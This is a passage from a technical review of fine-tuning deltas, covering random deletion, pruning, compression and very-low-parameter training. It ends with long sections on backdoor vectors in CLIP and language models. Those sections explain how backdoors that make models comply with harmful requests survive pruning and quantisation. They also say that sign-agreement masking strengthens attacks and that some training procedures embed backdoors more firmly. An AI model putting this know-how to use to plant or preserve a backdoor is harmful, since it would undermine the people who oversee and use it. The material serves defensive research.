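The second remedy acts during fine-tuning. The usual training procedure includes weight decay, a slight pull on every weight towards zero. Deng and colleagues replace it with a pull towards the base model's weights, which keeps the delta small. Both remedies help a great deal with 99% of the delta deleted:

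| Model and test | Before deletion | Ordinary multiplier | Smaller multiplier | Regularised fine-tuning, ordinary multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, CoLA | 56.24 | 4.25 | 48.96 | 57.24 |
| BERT, SST-2 | 90.25 | 51.00 | 85.64 | 88.17 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 92.09 | 51.81 | 86.56 | 91.95 |
| Image model ViT, CIFAR-100 | 91.98 | 32.74 | 84.11 | 83.84 |
| WizardMath-7B, GSM8K | 54.90 | 0.00 | 35.63 | not tested |
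| MetaMath-13B, GSM8K | 72.32 | 0.00 | 44.73 | not tested |

The remaining 1% of WizardMath's entries were enough for a score of 35.63, but this was not visible with the excessive multiplier. The smaller multiplier did not consistently reduce the variation across repeated random deletions. In eight comparisons on BERT and RoBERTa, the standard deviation fell in four and rose in four. The largest fall was from 6.07 to 0.62 points, on BERT's paraphrase test.

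Choosing a separate multiplier for each layer raised BERT's CoLA score further, to 53.12, but did not consistently help the mathematics models. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* applies the same logic without test data, using smaller multipliers for deltas with a larger trace norm (the sum of the singular values) and deleting less from layers whose entries vary more.

Regularised fine-tuning did little harm to performance on the four language tests. Before any deletion, its scores ranged from 2.83 points below those of ordinary fine-tuning to 3.03 points above. With BERT-Large, a bigger version of BERT, Deng and colleagues could then delete 99.9% of the delta and still score 86.3 on a test of sentence similarity. Full fine-tuning scored 86.9, and ordinary DARE scored zero. The skill was the same, but regularised training had produced a delta that tolerated far more deletion. A failure at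 99.9% is therefore better evidence about one particular delta than about how much change the skill requires.

### Why magnitude pruning wins on large deltas

Magnitude pruning introduces no random error, but it always loses the small contributions. If it deletes everything, the output returns to that of the base model. The error from random deletion has no such limit and can become larger than the whole delta.

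Suppose the sizes of the 4,096 contributions follow a bell curve. If they all have the same sign, deleting the smallest 90% removes 74% of the change, while deleting a random 90% and rescaling the rest is typically off by only 6%. If their signs are random, the smallest 30% account for only 1.5% of the sum of squares, so deleting them causes an error about a fifth as large as deleting a random 30% and rescaling the rest. Magnitude pruning is therefore safer when random error is the main danger, as it is with large deltas.

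The measurements agree with this. With 95% of the delta deleted, MetaMath-7B scored 58.22 on GSM8K after random deletion and 22.82 after magnitude pruning. For MetaMath-llema, whose delta is more than 20 times as large, the order reverses at much lower drop rates:

| Method | 10% deleted | 30% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude pruning | 63.0 | 61.0 | 47.5 | 32.0 |
| Wanda | 63.0 | 62.5 | 54.5 | 32.5 |
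| Random, not rescaled | 52.5 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Random, rescaled | 51.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pruning method Wanda ranks each entry by its size times the typical size of its input, which comes closer to ranking entries by their contributions. Deng and colleagues recommend it for large deltas when retraining is not possible. They expect such methods to work best when most contributions are close to zero and few are extreme.

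Training can also produce deltas that suit magnitude pruning. Another version of the regularised fine-tuning pulls weights towards their base values equally strongly however small the difference, which drives many delta entries close to zero. RoBERTa trained this way scored 91.86 on SST-2 after magnitude pruning removed 99% of the entries, compared with 68.00 after ordinary fine-tuning and the same pruning. The version that keeps all entries small scored 91.95 after random deletion at the same rate. The same skill in the same base model can therefore depend on a small set of large entries or be spread so widely that almost any 1% of the entries is enough.

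### An explanation based on the loss

Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, explain random deletion by its effect on the loss, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. They estimate an edit's effect by moving from the fine-tuned weights to the edited weights in small steps, multiplying each weight's gradient by its change at each step, and adding up the results.

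Random deletion changes a dropped entry w by −w and a remaining entry w by w × p/(1 − p). Let S be the sum of w × g over all entries. If both groups are representative samples, the dropped entries contribute −p × S to the predicted change in the loss and the remaining ones contribute (1 − p) × S × p/(1 − p) = p × S, so the total predicted change is zero.

The prediction is zero at every drop rate, so it cannot explain why models collapse at 99%, or at 10% when the delta is large. It relies on the law of large numbers, which needs many products w × g of comparable size, not just many weights. It also assumes that these products don't depend on which entries were dropped. This is true at the first step, where the gradient is computed at the fine-tuned weights, but later gradients are computed at partly edited weights, which do depend on which entries were dropped.

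Taking into account how the gradient changes along the way adds a term to the average change in the loss. To a first approximation it is:

½ × p/(1 − p) × (h₁w₁² + h₂w₂² + …)

Here h is the curvature of the loss for each weight, which is usually positive after successful training. The term contains the same factor p/(1 − p) and the same squared entries as the variance of an output. Including this term makes the loss-based explanation also predict problems at high drop rates and with large deltas.

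In their experiments, Tang and colleagues generalise the deletion. They multiply one group of entries by a number k instead of by zero, and the others by (1 − kp)/(1 − p) to compensate. They chose the first group at random, or by whether the entry was negative, or by whether its product with the gradient was negative. These are GSM8K scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Entries multiplied by k | k = 0.5 | k = 0.9 | k = 1.1 | k = 1.5 |
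|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 76.35 | 76.19 | 75.89 | 75.59 |
| Negative entries | 74.15 | 76.04 | 75.59 | 74.83 |
| Entries with a negative product | 0.00 | 26.76 | 0.15 | 0.00 |

They conclude that a model keeps its performance if and only if the edit is random with respect to these products. The last row does show that small changes do a lot of damage when they line up with the gradient. But randomness is not sufficient, because models fail at a drop rate of 0.99 even though DARE chooses the entries at random.

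The result for k = 1.1 also contradicts the estimate behind the theory. That edit enlarges the entries with negative products and shrinks those with positive products. Both changes should lower the loss, but the score fell to almost zero. Either the edit was too large for a calculation based on gradients at the starting point, or a lower loss did not lead to better answers.

Tang and colleagues also found that performance can survive a negative k, which reverses the signs of the chosen entries. They infer that the direction of each change matters less than the collective behaviour of the delta. A more modest explanation comes from the variance, which for a general k is (1 − k)² times the variance for plain deletion. Reversing a random tenth of the entries and rescaling the rest therefore causes about as much error as deleting 31% of all entries. Most of the deltas in these experiments can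 easily tolerate that much error. Reversing a large share of the signs would be a much harder test.

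## Compressing the delta and training very few parameters

A model that still works after random parts of its delta are deleted can tolerate large errors there, so it should also tolerate rounding. Compression methods use this tolerance to store a finished delta in a much smaller file. Another approach limits the change in advance by letting training adjust only a few numbers. When either approach works, it sets an upper limit on how much information a skill requires on top of the base model.

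### Large entries and signs

TIES-Merging (Yadav et al., 2023) keeps only the largest entries of each delta, then resolves sign conflicts between the deltas. If three models change the same weight by 0.05, 0.02 and −0.04, the positive changes outweigh the negative one, so the method discards the −0.04 and averages the other two. The merged change is 0.035, whereas a plain average would be 0.01.

The sign step matters only when there are several models. For a single delta, TIES-Merging amounts to magnitude pruning, which Tang and colleagues class among the edits that slightly lower performance. It also saves less space than the number of deleted entries suggests. A random seed cannot recreate positions that depend on the delta's values, so the file has to list them. If a share s of the entries remains and their positions follow no pattern, even the most compact list takes this many bits per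 entry of the original delta:

−s × log₂ s − (1 − s) × log₂(1 − s)

Keeping the largest fifth therefore costs 0.72 bits per entry for the positions alone.

Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, do the reverse: they keep the sign of every entry and discard its individual size. Each matrix gets a single scale, the average absolute value of its entries, which minimises the squared error. In the first small delta, all four entries are positive and average 0.03:

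```
     delta            signs        signs × 0.03
  0.01   0.02         +   +         0.03   0.03
  0.03   0.06         +   +         0.03   0.03
```

The sum is still 0.12, although three of the four entries are wrong. If a delta's entries follow a bell curve, this rounding loses 1 − 2/π, or 36%, of the squared norm, so the error is 60% as long as the delta. Random deletion at a drop rate of 0.9 causes an error three times as long as the delta, but those errors are independent and partly cancel. BitDelta's errors are systematic, because it enlarges every small entry and shrinks every large one.

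A second step adjusts the scales, one number per matrix, until the compressed model's outputs match those of the fine-tuned model as closely as possible on 800 short pieces of ordinary web text. This takes about ten minutes for a 70B model. The last column gives the share of the fine-tuning gain that remains after both steps:

| Model and test | Base | Fine-tuned | Before adjustment | After adjustment | Share kept |
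|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B, GSM8K | 13.57 | 22.74 | 18.27 | 20.24 | 73% |
| Llama-2-Chat-7B, TruthfulQA | 38.96 | 45.32 | 41.10 | 44.95 | 94% |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B, GSM8K | 22.74 | 33.13 | 33.36 | 31.92 | 88% |
| WizardLM-13B, GSM8K | 22.74 | 42.38 | 42.08 | 41.62 | 96% |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B, TruthfulQA | 44.82 | 52.77 | 41.63 | 51.37 | 82% |

The chat models, which had coped badly with random deletion, keep most of what they gained.

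Liu and colleagues also kept only the strongest directions of the Llama-2-Chat-7B delta. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows, storing 128 directions in 16-bit numbers takes the same space as storing one bit per entry. The model with this compressed delta scored 17.82 on GSM8K before the adjustment. After it, the score was 11.83, below the base model's 13.57. The delta of a fully fine-tuned model spreads over many directions, so limiting its rank can discard a skill that another format would preserve with the same number of bits.

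### Compression results from 2025 and 2026

A method that stores something about every entry needs at least one bit per entry, so it can make the file at most 16 times smaller than a 16-bit delta, and compressing further requires deleting entries. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* introduces UltraDelta, which rounds every entry to one of 16 values (4 bits) and then randomly deletes most entries within each group of equal values. It also uses the smaller multipliers and uneven deletion across layers described earlier. For 7B models it deletes 95% of the entries, which gives a compression ratio of (16/4) × (1/0.05) = 80.

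The first four rows below are averages over three models, one each for mathematics, programming and chat. Delta-CoMe, one of the older methods in the comparison, splits the delta into directions and stores the stronger directions more precisely.

| Method | Models and tests | Ratio | Fine-tuned | Compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitDelta | 7B, three tests | 16 | 45.37 | 41.89 |
| Delta-CoMe | 7B, three tests | 16 | 45.37 | 42.52 |
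| UltraDelta | 7B, three tests | 80 | 45.37 | 45.57 |
| UltraDelta | 13B, three tests | 133 | 50.94 | 52.05 |
| UltraDelta | T5-base, eight language tasks | 800 | 86.37 | 86.74 |
| UltraDelta | ViT-L/14, eight image tasks | 400 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| UltraDelta | BEiT-3, questions about pictures | 40 | 83.49 | 75.66 |

These ratios count only the surviving values, not their positions. Without a seed, storing the positions would take at least another 0.29 bits per entry of the delta at a deletion rate of 95%, and the ratio of 80 would fall to about 33. Deng and colleagues found that deleting 99% of a BERT delta reduced its file from 417.7 to 11.4 megabytes, a factor of 37 instead of 100. The smaller file uses about 11 bytes for each surviving entry. The value takes four of these, and the positions presumably account for most of the rest.

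The language models in the UltraDelta experiments have fairly small deltas. On newer models with larger deltas, Li and colleagues found that BitDelta lost 56% of the fine-tuning gain and Delta-CoMe lost 14%, though Delta-CoMe's files were twice as large. BitDelta did worst on reasoning models. One with 32 billion weights scored 92.65 on MATH after fine-tuning but 22.75 after BitDelta compression, far below its base model's 62.40. A rough copy of a large delta can therefore damage abilities that the base model already had. Li and colleagues did not test UltraDelta, so it is unclear whether a compression ratio of 80 is possible for such models.

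Their own method, D-QRELO, first stores the signs and one scale per matrix, as BitDelta does. It then subtracts this approximation from the delta and stores the strongest directions of the remainder. Each part takes a sixteenth of the original size. The signs alone lose 56% of the gain and the strongest directions of the delta alone lose 59%, but the two steps together lose only 6%. Storing twice as many directions without the signs loses 36%. This fits the spectrum Altaf measured. The low-rank correction captures its few strong directions, and the signs capture its long tail of weak ones reasonably well.

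All these methods store an approximation of the delta, and an exact copy takes much more space. *ULPack* (2026) losslessly compressed the difference between GPT-2 and a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. The resulting file was 66% of the size of the 32-bit weights that were compared, while an earlier lossless method reached 68%. Most of the information in a delta records the exact course of one training run, and a model can perform well without it.

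### Limiting what training can change

Compressing a finished delta only works if it has a short approximation. Training under a limit can search for a different delta that meets the limit. Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on a mathematics model based on Llama 3.1 8B. Keeping only the finished delta's strongest directions gave a MATH score of 33.8. LoRA, which imposes the same kind of structure during training, scored 49.8 with about the same number of stored values. Full fine-tuning scored 61.2.

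Researchers had tried much stricter limits before LoRA. Li and colleagues (a different group) proposed a way to measure the intrinsic dimension of a learning problem in 2018, and Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied the idea to the fine-tuning of language models in 2020. The method replaces the free choice of a delta with a fixed random map:

new weights = base weights + P × v

Here v is a short list of trainable numbers, and P is a random matrix that spreads them over all the model's weights. The experimenter lengthens v until the model reaches a chosen share of full fine-tuning's performance, and that length is the intrinsic dimension. It depends on both the task and the base model, since a base model that is already close to the solution needs a shorter v.

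### The small subnetwork in reinforcement learning

Ordinary reinforcement learning leaves many weights unchanged even when all of them are free to change. Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether training only the weights that do change is enough. They trained a model, noted which weights had changed, and then trained it again from the same starting point with all the others frozen. They used DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and PRIME, which also rewards intermediate steps. Average test scores were slightly higher in the second run, at 41.9 compared with 40.3 for DPO and 72.2 compared with 69.8 for PRIME.

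The two runs also ended with similar weights. At a tolerance of 0.00001, 94.0% of the weights matched when training used DPO and 90.5% when it used PRIME. All of them matched at a tolerance of 0.0001, but this is weak evidence of similarity because many delta entries are no larger than that. The "small subnetwork" in the paper's title consists of changed weights scattered thinly across nearly every matrix in the model.

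The training data seems to affect how many weights change more than the choice of reinforcement learning does. Supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged. DPO on text unlike the model's own left only 6.8% unchanged in one model and 7.7% in another. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that training on text to which the model already assigns high probability requires little change to the weights.

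Rounding to bfloat16 also hides many small changes. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step of reinforcement learning, but a typical update is about 0.000003, less than a tenth of the amount needed to change a bfloat16 weight of 0.01. Training software usually keeps a 32-bit copy in which such updates add up, so the bfloat16 weight may change many steps later, or never. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found the same pattern in a 30-billion-weight model under five versions of reinforcement learning, where the update became sparse only when the software converted the weights to 16 bits.

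Two interventions support this explanation. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, which makes each update larger, and most of the sparsity disappeared. Both they and Miahi and Belilovsky cite *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), which found that the sparsity vanishes with 32-bit numbers. Performance did not improve, so the skill evidently did not need the small changes that rounding erases. But rounding does not explain everything. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same starting model on different data, and the changed weights overlapped more than chance would predict (0.58 against about 0.43 in one matrix, where 1 means identical sets).

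How much the weights change is also a poor guide to how much else in the model changes. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for what predicts how much a model forgets when it learns a new task. The size of the weight change, its sparsity and the rank of the gradients did not predict forgetting consistently. The shift in the model's output probabilities on the new task was a better predictor, accounting for 71% of the variation in forgetting among language models and 96% in a small image experiment.

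### Thirteen trained numbers

LoRA cannot go below a certain size, because even at rank 1 it trains a row and a column for every matrix. For Llama 3 8B that comes to about 3 million numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, remove this minimum with a method called TinyLoRA. They split each base matrix into its directions, keep the two strongest, and allow only changes that recombine them:

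delta = U × Σ × (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vₙPₙ) × Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from the base weight matrix and describe its two strongest directions. The P matrices are fixed, random and two by two. Training sets the numbers v₁ to vₙ, which many weight matrices can share. If all the weight matrices share a single v, the whole model has one trainable number.

That one number can still change every weight. Suppose the fixed part of the formula produced the first small delta, with entries 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06. A v of 2 would double all four entries, and a v of −1 would flip their signs. In a real model, the fixed parts are matrices with millions of non-zero entries each. A TinyLoRA delta therefore has many non-zero entries, but its rank is at most 2 in each matrix and it takes very few bits to store. Its norm depends on v and can be any size.

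Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in this way with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The average covers GSM8K and five harder tests:

| Trained numbers | GSM8K | Average of six tests | Share of full gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.2 | 40.3 | 0% |
| 13 | 91.8 | 50.1 | 66% |
| 196 | 92.2 | 53.2 | 87% |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 54.6 | 96% |
| 7.6 billion (all) | 91.7 | 55.2 | 100% |

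The paper's best-known result is that training 13 parameters raised a model's GSM8K score from 76% to 91%. The table lists the same model at 88.2% before training. Morris and colleagues took that figure from another group's evaluation and do not explain why it differs from the 76%. Measured from the higher baseline, the gain is less than 4 points instead of 15. If the baselines differ because of the prompt or the required answer format, part of the 15-point gain may come from learning the format. The average over six tests is better evidence that training 13 parameters can have a substantial effect, because it rose by 9.8 points, compared with 14.9 for full fine-tuning.

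The result depends heavily on the base model. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, training 16 numbers produced only 29% of the full gain. Llama models typically needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in its earlier training. They also suggest that the base model already has the knowledge and that training mainly changes its style, for example by making its solutions longer. Yu and colleagues concluded something similar from their deletion experiments, but the evidence here is stronger because 13 numbers cannot store much mathematics.

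The training method matters too. With supervised fine-tuning, training 13 parameters raised the GSM8K score from 76% to 83%, and training 120 raised it to 84%. Reinforcement learning reached 91% and 95% with the same parameter counts. Morris and colleagues explain this by the amount of information in the training signal. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the wording of a worked solution, including many details that may not help. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and receives one bit for each, indicating whether it is right. Their GSM8K runs used 7,500 problems, four attempts at each and three passes through the data, so the rewards contained at most 90,000 bits, or about 11 kilobytes.

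### The sizes in bytes

For a model with 7 billion weights, the descriptions have these sizes:

| Contents of the file | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Full delta, 16 bits per entry | 7 billion × 2 bytes | 14 GB |
| One sign bit per entry | 7 billion ÷ 8 bytes | 0.9 GB |
| Random 1% of entries, positions from a seed | 70 million × 2 bytes | 140 MB |
| 13 numbers of 16 bits | 13 × 2 bytes | 26 bytes |

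BitDelta's scales would add less than a kilobyte. If the third file stored a list of positions instead of a seed, it would grow by at least 70 MB. If reinforcement learning changed a fifth of the weights, a sparse delta would need 2.8 GB for their values and another 0.6 GB for their positions, together almost four times the size of a delta that stores one bit for every entry.

Some of the files preserve a skill better than others. Llama-2-Chat-7B kept 73% of its gain on GSM8K with one bit per delta entry, while WizardMath-7B kept at most about two thirds of its score with 1% of the delta's entries. The 26 bytes describe a different delta that produces a similar improvement, rather than a compressed version of the delta from full fine-tuning.

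These sizes are upper bounds, since a smaller file might also have worked, and they hold only for a given base model. The 26 bytes select one of 2²⁰⁸ possible deltas, and the base model determines what each one does. The same 13 numbers would produce a different, probably useless, change in another model. The file also leaves out the program that turns the numbers into a delta, but that program is short and the same for every task. Finding the 13 values took a full run of reinforcement learning, even though the file that stores them is short.

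### What resists compression

A delta that teaches a model new facts can't be compressed below the information those facts contain. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model a thousand random ten-digit telephone numbers. Each contains about 33 bits that the base model cannot predict, so any delta that stores them all without error takes at least 4.2 kilobytes. Twenty-six bytes could hold only six of the numbers. The minimum size is much smaller for a skill that the base model can nearly perform already.

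The same reasoning applies to backdoors. If a backdoor makes the model switch to German after a trigger, the delta has to encode the trigger and the switch, but not German itself, which the base model already knows. A backdoor that makes the model recite a secret text has to contain the text. These are minimum sizes, and ordinary training may produce a far larger delta.

Continued pre-training, in which a base model reads billions more words, teaches it many new facts as well as new skills. There is no comparable minimum for it, but the evidence suggests that its deltas compress badly. The two deltas that covered such training, those of WizardCoder measured against Llama 2 and of MetaMath-llema, were the ones that random deletion damaged at a drop rate of only 10%. Biderman and colleagues, cited by Liu and colleagues, also found that LoRA did significantly worse than full fine-tuning in mathematics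 and programming. That result seems to conflict with TinyLoRA's success in mathematics, but TinyLoRA used reinforcement learning on a model already trained to follow instructions.

Longer fine-tuning and harder tasks also make compression more difficult. As Li and colleagues added training examples, the delta's entropy, which measures how unpredictable its entries are, rose from 8.9 to 9.8. After compression with their method, an 8-billion-weight reasoning model kept 88% of its fine-tuning gain on MATH but only 54% on the harder AIME problems.

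## Measuring a backdoor as a weight change

A mathematics test can measure what fine-tuning on mathematics adds to a model, but a backdoor is harder to isolate because a backdoored model's delta also contains an ordinary skill. Pawlak and colleagues separate the two with a backdoor vector, which is the difference between the weights of a backdoored model and those of a clean model fine-tuned on the same task. The subtraction cancels the base weights and whatever both runs learned about the task. The team computed these vectors for CLIP's image encoder, using image datasets with 100 classes each and a trigger that covers 1% of the picture. They compared the BadNets attack, whose trigger is a fixed pattern, with BadMerging, in which the attacker optimises the trigger against the base model.

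They then multiplied the backdoor vector by a number λ and added it to the clean model, so that λ = 0 gives the clean model and λ = 1 gives the backdoored one. As λ grew, the attack success rate rose steeply while accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed level.

Part of the steepness comes from how researchers count successes. A triggered picture counts as a success whenever the attacker's class gets the highest score, however narrowly. A vector at half strength may therefore produce almost no successes, and doubling a vector that already works may not add any. This makes the attack success rate a poor measure of how much of a backdoor a model contains.

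The steady accuracy is also weak evidence about the size of the vector. Both ends of the scale are good models for the same task, and mixtures of such models usually work well. Adding part of the difference between two clean models would probably leave accuracy unchanged too.

### Sparsity and similarity

To find out whether a backdoor occupies fewer entries than an ordinary skill, Pawlak and colleagues used Hoyer sparsity. For a vector with n entries it is:

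(√n − sum of absolute values / norm) / (√n − 1)

The result is 0 if all entries have the same size and 1 if only one entry is non-zero. Of the two small example deltas from earlier, the one with four non-zero entries scores 0.30 and the one with two non-zero entries scores 0.59. A long vector whose entries follow a bell curve scores 0.20.

The ranges below cover three datasets.

| Vectors | Hoyer sparsity | Cosine similarity of pairs |
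|---|---|---|
| Whole deltas from the same task | 0.319–0.327 | 0.54–0.56 |
| BadNets backdoor vectors | 0.324–0.330 | 0.39–0.47 |
| BadMerging backdoor vectors | 0.326–0.333 | 0.60–0.72 |

The backdoor vectors are hardly sparser than the full fine-tuning deltas, so training does not naturally produce a backdoor vector with only a few important entries. Even an attack whose trigger covers 1% of an image still comes with weight changes throughout the network.

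The backdoor vectors also resemble one another. A BadNets vector and a BadMerging vector have a cosine similarity of 0.50 to 0.67, even though the attacks use different kinds of trigger. Adding the vector of one backdoor to a model made another backdoor more effective. The effect was strongest when the two differed only in random seed or trigger position, and weaker when they had different target classes or came from different tasks. Vectors from small triggers strengthened attacks with larger triggers more than the reverse. Pawlak and colleagues conclude that many backdoors share a common structure, and they use this to weaken unknown backdoors by subtracting the vector of a known one.

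Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, found similar evidence in language models by comparing activations instead of weights. They implanted two backdoors in the same model, both of which made it comply with harmful requests, and recorded how each trigger changed the model's activations. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity of these changes was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 when one trigger was a word and the other a writing style or sentence structure. Training the model to ignore one trigger also nearly disabled the other. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) likewise reports that removing one backdoor from Llama 3.1 8B removed others.

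The effect nearly vanished when the two backdoors had different purposes. A defence built around a backdoor that makes the model insult its user barely weakened one that makes it comply with harmful requests. Backdoors with the same purpose therefore seem to share the behaviour, or the switch into it, more than the recognition of the trigger. If so, adding a second trigger for the same behaviour may need a much smaller weight change than adding the first, although neither team measured this in the weights.

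### Noise from two training runs

A backdoor vector contains more than the backdoor. Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same data gives different weights each time, because the order of the examples and other random choices differ. Written out, the subtraction is:

```
backdoored delta  =  task + backdoor + noise of run 1
clean delta       =  task            + noise of run 2
backdoor vector   =         backdoor + noise of run 1 - noise of run 2
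```

The two noise terms are independent, so they do not cancel. Their squared norms add up.

The cosine similarities in the table show how large this noise is. Two vectors of equal length with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) times that length apart, which is 93% to 96% of the length for c = 0.54 to 0.56. Two models fine-tuned on the same task without any backdoor are thus almost as far from each other as each is from the base model. Subtracting one from the other would give a "backdoor vector" nearly as long as a whole delta, even though neither model has a backdoor.

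This weakens the conclusion about sparsity. If a backdoor occupied one entry in a thousand and was a tenth as long as the noise around it, the Hoyer sparsity of the whole vector would rise only from 0.327 to about 0.328. The backdoor vectors of Pawlak and colleagues scored 0.001 to 0.007 higher than the task deltas, so their measurements rule out a concentrated backdoor that makes up most of the vector, but not a small, concentrated one inside a large amount of noise.

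The similarities between backdoor vectors are also ambiguous. If both vectors are computed by subtracting the same clean run, they share its noise, which alone gives a cosine similarity of about 0.5. If all four runs (two backdoored and two clean) are separate, noise contributes nothing on average. A similarity of 0.6 then means the vectors have about 60% of their squared norm in common, and the backdoor would be a large part of the weight change. Experiments in which one backdoor strengthens another are better evidence of shared structure, because random noise would not make a particular trigger work.

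Researchers could reduce the noise by using the same random seed for both runs and, where the poisoned data allow it, the same order of examples. They could also average many backdoored runs and many clean runs before subtracting. Averaging ten of each would reduce the norm of the noise to about a third. Neither method would find the smallest possible backdoor, but the norm and sparsity of the result would mainly describe the backdoor.

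### Entries that agree in sign

Pawlak and colleagues also tried to pick out the entries that matter. They subtracted each of several clean runs from one backdoored run and added the resulting backdoor vectors together. They kept only the entries that had the same sign in every vector and set the rest to zero. As a control, they shuffled the positions of the kept entries to make a random mask that kept the same number.

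To test the results, they merged one model carrying the vector with nine clean models from the same task. The numbers are attack success rates in per cent, averaged over five target classes:

| Vector | BadNets, CIFAR-100 | BadNets, ImageNet100 | BadMerging, CIFAR-100 | BadMerging, ImageNet100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single backdoor vector | 0.20 | 0.26 | 27.29 | 84.01 |
| Average of several | 0.21 | 0.27 | 27.56 | 84.79 |
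| Sum, random mask | 0.23 | 0.33 | 35.93 | 92.55 |
| Sum, sign-agreement mask | 12.23 | 29.45 | 97.21 | 99.99 |

Accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed. The sign-agreement mask beat the random mask in all four columns, and Pawlak and colleagues conclude that sign consistency is the key to a strong attack.

The random mask gives a reason for doubt, because it did better than the plain average even though it deletes entries regardless of whether they are harmful. This is probably because the masked vectors are sums, and the sum of five vectors is five times as long as their average. The sum can therefore have a larger effect than the average even after most of its entries are deleted.

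The entries that agree in sign are probably also larger than the rest. Suppose five backdoor vectors are made, each by subtracting a different clean run from the same backdoored run. For a given weight, the five differences have the same sign only if the backdoored run has the highest or lowest value of the six runs. If the backdoored run were just another clean run, this would happen for a third of the weights, and the mask would keep the entries where that run differed most from the others.

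How much larger they are depends on how each weight's values are distributed across runs. If they follow a bell curve, the third of the weights that agree in sign holds 74% of the squared norm of the sum, while a random third holds 33%. The sign-agreement mask then gives a vector about 1.5 times as long as the random mask does, with a component along the sum that is 2.2 times as large. Attack success rises steeply with the scale of the vector, so this difference could explain a good part of the gain.

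The same assumptions predict a Hoyer sparsity of about 0.55 after the mask, again without any backdoor. Pawlak and colleagues measured 0.54 to 0.55 for BadMerging and 0.52 to 0.53 for BadNets, so the procedure would produce the higher sparsity from training noise alone. The measured values also imply that the mask kept at least a fifth of all entries.

The attack success rate of BadMerging on CIFAR-100 rose from 27% with one vector to 55%, 80%, 92% and 97% with two, three, four and five. The sum also grows longer with each vector, so these results don't show whether sign agreement or size made the attack stronger. Subtracting more clean runs averages out their noise, but the backdoored run's noise remains in every vector with the same sign, so the mask cannot separate it from the backdoor.

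Pawlak and colleagues do not report the norms. A fair comparison would scale the randomly masked vector to the same norm as the sign-agreement one. A second control would keep the largest entries of the sum, regardless of their signs. If the sign-agreement mask still did better, that would be good evidence that it selects entries that matter more to the backdoor than expected from their size.

### Deleting parts of a backdoored delta

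The most direct comparison would be to delete a growing share of one backdoored delta's entries at random, rescale the rest, and plot how the attack success rate and the score on the ordinary task change. Literature searches found no published experiment of this kind. Several studies are similar, but each differs in an important way.

Iwahana and colleagues used pruning as a baseline for their defence. They implanted backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA, then used magnitude pruning to set half of the LoRA parameters to zero. In a separate test they rounded the model's weights to 4 bits. The numbers are attack success rates in per cent:

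| Trigger | Before | Half of LoRA parameters zeroed | Weights rounded to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string of letters | 83.84 | 74.75 | 82.83 |
| Shakespearean style | 92.93 | 91.92 | 87.88 |
| Sentence structure | 77.78 | 70.71 | 68.69 |

The backdoors mostly survived pruning. The largest drop in any rate was 9 points, but each rate comes from one run with 99 prompts, so that drop is a difference of nine prompts and may be partly chance. The pruned models' average score for helpful conversation, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose slightly in two cases and fell slightly in one.

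This was a mild test, because if the parameters follow a bell curve, the smallest half hold only 7% of their squared norm. Zeroing half of the parameters also leaves most entries of the LoRA delta non-zero, since each entry is a sum of several products of parameters. The conversation score does not show whether a fine-tuned skill survived, because the model could already hold a conversation before the LoRA training. The result shows that the backdoors did not depend on the smallest parameters, but it gives little evidence of how many of the others they needed.

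Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, come closer to the missing experiment. They reset randomly chosen weights in backdoored versions of the language model BERT to their base values, which deletes those entries of the delta. With about 30% of the delta left, a backdoor triggered by a single word in film reviews was gone, but accuracy had also dropped significantly. Retraining on 64 clean sentences restored most of the accuracy without bringing back the backdoor. The same retraining without the deletion left the attack success rate at 100%.

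But Zhang and colleagues did not rescale the remaining entries, so the backdoor may have disappeared because the whole delta was weaker, not because it depended on the deleted entries.

They also tried keeping the largest entries of the delta instead of random ones, and the backdoor survived until they cut the share to about 5%. If the entries follow a bell curve, the largest 5% hold 28% of the delta's squared norm, nearly as much as a random 30%. Both thresholds therefore fit a backdoor that is spread over large and small entries much as the rest of the delta is, so the 5% result doesn't show that the backdoor sits in the largest entries.

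Other backdoors were harder to remove. In one case, where the trigger was a sentence and the task was to compare two texts, the attack success rate stayed above 70% whatever share of the delta remained. The way the attacker trained the model also mattered. For IMDB film reviews with a word as the trigger, the attack success rate after deletion and retraining was 9% when the attacker had added the backdoor to an already fine-tuned model, and 66% when the model had learned the task and the backdoor together. Because how firmly a backdoor is embedded depends partly on the training procedure, no single measurement can give the size of backdoors in general.

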